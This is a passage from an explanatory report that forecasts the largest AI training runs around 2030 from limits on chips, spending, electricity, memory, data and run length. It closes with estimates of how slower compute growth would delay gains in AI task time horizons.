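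| Date | Growth of 5x a year | Growth of 2.5x a year | Largest site, 90 days, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| November 2026 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| January 2028 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁸ |
| Mid-2030 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²⁸ | – |

To stay on the faster line in late 2026, a company would have to use the entire largest site in the world for one training run lasting three months. By 2028, even that would not be enough. Switching to 8-bit numbers would double the figures in the last column but still leave Hyperion slightly short, so the company would have to combine several sites.

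The 5x trend also requires a large share of the world's chips. If the stock of running chips keeps growing 2.5x a year, it will reach nearly 900 million H100-equivalents by mid-2030. A 90-day run of 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP would then take almost 60% of them using 16-bit numbers, or about 30% using 8-bit numbers. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied company might have a third of AI capacity and use 80% of it for one run, or 26% of the total. Even with 8-bit numbers, the 5x trend would therefore need slightly more chips in 2030 than the best-supplied company could give to a single run. This also assumes that the stock keeps growing 2.5x a year until then, which is far from certain.

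### Growth by taking a larger share

Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it is under way.

In May 2026 Epoch AI made a similar argument about whole companies. OpenAI's computing power had grown about 4x a year, while the world's stock had tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the industry because other companies still used most of the chips. If the two together have 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total, their share after *t* years is

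20% × (4/3)^*t*

At this rate, their share of the world's AI chips would double in about two and a half years, exceed 80% after five and reach 100% after 5.6, which is impossible while Google, Meta and others also want chips. Epoch AI adds that the room for growth will run out sooner if four or five leading developers all grow this fast.

The limit may be closer than that example suggests. The world's stock has more recently been growing about 2.6x a year. If the two companies still grew 4x a year, they would use up the remaining supply in less than four years, by late 2029. But their growth would slow well before then, as they bid against each other and everyone else for the same chips.

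A developer can postpone the limit by devoting a larger share of its computing power to one training run. This too can happen only once, and it leaves fewer chips for experiments and paying users.

Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. A dollar buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing power each year, so increasing computing power 4x a year would require spending to rise 2.7x to 3.1x a year. Spending would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to between $20 trillion and $30 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of world economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

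Even the slower trend, in which chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year, requires spending to rise 1.7x to 1.9x a year. Spending would then grow from about $1 trillion in 2026 to between $8 trillion and $13 trillion in 2030.

### Money

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, almost 1% of gross world product. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. Forecasts for the next few years differ widely:

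| Source | Companies | 2026 | 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* | Hyperscalers | $777 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.1–1.2 trillion a year to 2030 |
| S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) | Hyperscalers | – | over $1.3 trillion | – |
| Telecompaper, citing TrendForce | Nine American and Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | – |

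If analysts are right that spending will level off after 2027, the computing power that companies buy each year will grow mainly because chips improve. If computing power per dollar grows 1.3x a year, the running stock would reach about 300 million H100-equivalents by mid-2030, a third of what growth of 2.5x a year would give. A 90-day training run on a tenth of those chips could still do between 1 and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, depending on the number format. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast could therefore prove correct even if spending stays flat for several years. The analysts' consensus may also be too low, as it was at the start of 2026.

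Companies have so far paid for most of this growth from operating cash flow, but spending is outgrowing it. According to The Next Web, Epoch AI estimated that spending was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. S&P Global Ratings expects the six largest hyperscalers to spend more than they take in in both 2026 and 2027, and to rely more on debt, leases and guarantees.

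Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's computing, which Anthropic announced plans for when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for over a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Five data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion.

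Most of the lenders did not rely on Anthropic alone for repayment. Broadcom, which sells the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt, and the largest guaranteed part pays 5.75% interest. The unguaranteed $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. Google supports the data-centre rents. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This is convincing for the next year or two, but less so for 2030, because the guarantees move the risk to suppliers that are also heavily exposed to AI. The lenders and Broadcom hope to extend the scheme to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same price, the chips alone would cost about $700 billion.

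AI revenue would have to rise several-fold to justify even the present level of investment, but the usual argument is that it will grow enough to pay for further expansion. *AI in 2030* notes that the leading developers' revenue had been tripling each year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Anthropic's has grown faster than that, from an annualised $9 billion or so at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. Adding OpenAI's, which had passed $25 billion in February, gives about $72 billion, or about 7% of the year's AI capital spending. This total leaves out what cloud companies earn from other customers.

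A bolder version of the reply is that AI will raise output across the whole economy. *AI in 2030* cites a simplified economic model in which one large enough training run could automate all work, and the best level of AI investment quickly rises above 10% of world output. But investors would have to supply the trillions before seeing the growth that is supposed to repay them.

### Electricity

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast started from the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to save another factor of 2, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

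27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6 gigawatts

The assumption about longer runs now looks doubtful. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training has settled at around two months. Without the factor of 3 for longer runs, the same run would need about 17 gigawatts rather than 6. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. At that rate, 6 gigawatts would cost about $230 billion and 17 gigawatts about $650 billion.

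Extending the trend in the largest sites gives a result between the two forecasts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that their power and cost both doubled every year, reaching 300 megawatts and $7 billion in March 2025. At that rate, they would reach nearly 10 gigawatts and $224 billion by March 2030. Epoch AI put the likely limit for one campus lower, at 1 to 5 gigawatts in 2030, because few American power plants are larger and the most recent ones above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build. It estimated that a network of sites across the United States could supply one training run with 2 to 45 gigawatts, and that the data links between the sites would probably be fast enough.

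The total supply of electricity could limit growth more than the supply at any one site. If chips become 30% more efficient each year, the 900 million H100-equivalents implied by growth of 2.5x a year would draw about 220 gigawatts in mid-2030, not counting cooling. The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023. The 300 million H100-equivalents in the flat-spending case would need about 90 gigawatts, still several times what AI uses now.

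Developers can build their own power supply if they are willing to pay for it. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the power infrastructure for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that gas or solar plants could be ready three to five years after a decision to build. For a run in 2030, developers have to make most of those decisions by 2027.

### Chips and memory

Epoch AI expected chip manufacturing to limit training less than electricity would. Its central estimate in 2024 was that manufacturers could supply 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million) for a single training run by 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor.

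Memory has since become a more serious problem. According to *The finances of AI*, high-bandwidth memory accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. The shortage that raised the price of phones and gaming cards also affects data centres. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that DRAM and flash memory will account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

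Those shares have a striking consequence. TrendForce expected total spending to rise 50% in 2027, so spending on everything except memory would change by a factor of

1.5 × 0.32 / 0.53 ≈ 0.91

It would fall by 9%. TrendForce later raised its growth forecast to 60%, which still implies a small fall. All the extra money would go to memory, and much of it would pay for higher prices rather than more chips.

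A share of 68% is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that whole servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a large data centre, so the true effect is probably smaller. But if memory prices keep rising, computing power per dollar could grow more slowly than 1.3x a year, or even fall for a time, which would lower every projection based on spending.

Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

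### Training data

A larger training run needs more text as well as more chips. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens *D* for a run of *C* FLOP is

*D* = √(20 × *C* / 6)

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 800 trillion tokens, more than 50 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Epoch AI estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, enough for runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, but much of it is poor quality, so Epoch AI also counted images, audio and video, and assumed that models could train on the same data several times.

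At the low end of that range, data would limit training more than electricity would. *AI in 2030* warns that developers could exhaust the stock of public text before 2027, but expects them to find enough data, mainly by having models write it. Reinforcement learning, for example, uses computation to produce training material, but it works best where a program can check the answers. A run limited by human text might therefore still reach 10²⁹ FLOP, but improve the model's mathematics and programming more than its general knowledge.

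Epoch AI also considered the delay from passing results through a model's layers one after another. Processing more text at once spreads this delay over more tokens, but beyond a certain point the extra text in each step improves the model little. Epoch AI put the resulting limit on training at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more, too high to matter before 2030.

### How long a run can last

A developer that trains for too long ends up with an outdated model, because a rival that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose the computation a budget buys, adjusted for better methods, grows by a factor of *e*^*g* each year. With a fixed release date, a run that starts *L* years earlier achieves an amount proportional to

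*L* × *e*^(−*gL*)

This is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI uses growth rates of 1.35x a year for hardware and 3x a year for methods, so *g* = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.40. The best run length is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Since run lengths had been growing 1.4x a year, Epoch AI expected them to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

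Of 95 training runs up to early 2023 with known lengths, the longest took six months, which is within the limit. But developers used chips that were on average two and a half years old, so they were clearly not timing their runs to get the best hardware, as the theory assumes they do. New chips also come out only every year or two, and a company can use its old ones for something else after a run ends. Epoch AI itself points out that developers can add new chips partway through. The fear of releasing a model after a competitor is probably a stronger reason to keep runs short.

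If runs stop getting longer, annual growth falls by a factor of 1.4, from 5x to about 3.6x. If that happens in mid-2027, the trend would reach 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030 rather than 1.6 × 10³⁰. If it happened in 2025, as the reports of two-month runs suggest, the trend would reach 3 × 10²⁹. To make up the difference, developers would have to buy chips even faster.

### Paying users and public opposition

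Chips being used to answer users' questions are unavailable for training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) likewise reported that even record spending was not buying enough computing power to meet demand.

*AI in 2030* argues that demand for inference will not hold back training much. Using ten times as much computation for training can cut the computation needed for inference to roughly a tenth, at the same level of ability. A company that uses 100 units of computation for inference and 1 for training could get the same results from 10 of each, a total of 20 instead of 101. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the two amounts similar, and inference has taken between 60% and 80% of computation at large developers. The argument assumes that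 a company can wait for the better model. When customers are queueing and a rival has spare capacity, using computation to serve them now may be worth more than using it for training.

Public opposition and new laws are harder to quantify. *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Disputes over electricity have already affected individual projects. When Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300 megawatts, arguing that the arrangement avoided its share of the grid's costs. A refusal at one site may only move the project elsewhere, so opposition would reduce total world capacity only if many places refused at once. It could limit the largest campuses sooner, because few locations can supply several gigawatts.

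### Estimates for 2030

A forecast can also start from one company's plans for electricity. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach the "low double digits" of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example. A quarter of that capacity, running GB200s, could do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of 8-bit computation in 90 days. If capacity then grows 1.5x a year, to 40 gigawatts at the end of 2030, and newer chips provide about 4,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a quarter of the capacity could do about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2031. On these assumptions, the largest runs grow about 11-fold between 2028 and 2031, or only 2.2x a year.

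These are the projections side by side:

| Basis | Largest run around 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 5x a year from Grok 4 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 5x a year until runs stop getting longer in mid-2027 | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| 4x a year from Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| One company's electricity, early 2031 | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Flat spending after 2027, a tenth of all chips | 1–2 × 10²⁹ |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 10²⁹ |
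| 2.5x a year from Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Cotra's inputs | 9 × 10²⁷ |

*AI in 2030* also describes its forecast as 1,000 times the computation of the leading models of its time. If Grok 4 is the starting point, that would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which differs from the paper's other figure by a factor of five.

A range of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10²⁹ seems most likely. It would require the leading developers to take a larger share of the world's chips, but not a transformed economy. Results above 10³⁰ would require nearly every limit to ease at once. A result of 5 × 10²⁸ would mean that frontier runs grew no faster than the supply of chips, although they have outpaced it for years and still have room to do so. That result becomes plausible if memory prices stay high, if lenders withdraw, or if companies decide that they can earn more by using their chips for inference than for one enormous run. These figures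 describe what a company could do, but it may not want to, as OpenAI's choice of a smaller model for GPT-5 shows.

### What slower growth would do to AI's abilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures ability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of current methods. Those methods improve through experiments, which also need compute.

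If *A* is the efficiency of methods and *E* the computation used for experiments, they assume

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. When *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that of *E*. A slowdown in computation therefore does damage twice, by making training runs smaller and by slowing the discovery of better methods. Since the time horizon and OpenAI's research computing had both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that halving the growth rate of computation would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

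As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods are nearly the same. On logarithmic axes, the time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model's parameter count and amount of training text were balanced. The gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models, and the team does not consider the evidence decisive.

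OpenAI's own spending plans, as reported in 2025, show growth slowing from about 2028. The model projects that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029 if the old trend continued, but not until 2033 with the slowdown. The slowdown delays an 80% success rate on these tasks by seven years. The delay is longer for harder targets because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown begins.

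By the same rule, if growth in training computation fell from 5x to 2.5x a year, the time horizon would double about every 12 months instead of every 7. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) counts about eight doublings from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 to a full month of work. Those doublings would take about eight years instead of less than five.

Growth in the time horizon sped up in late 2024 while measured training compute stayed on its old trend, which is hard to reconcile with a strict link between computation and ability. Uncounted compute used for reinforcement learning could explain the mismatch, but a new method may also have raised ability faster than before. OpenAI's plans have changed too, and by 2026 it intended to spend about three times as much on computing as in the previous year.

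The largest uncertainty is whether AI systems will take over AI research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of experiments, rather than of researchers, holds back new methods. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that limits on computation will slow progress somewhat, and that more work on methods will make up part of the loss. It also describes substantial automation of AI research as likely once the time horizon reaches tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for systems that can complete month-long tasks.
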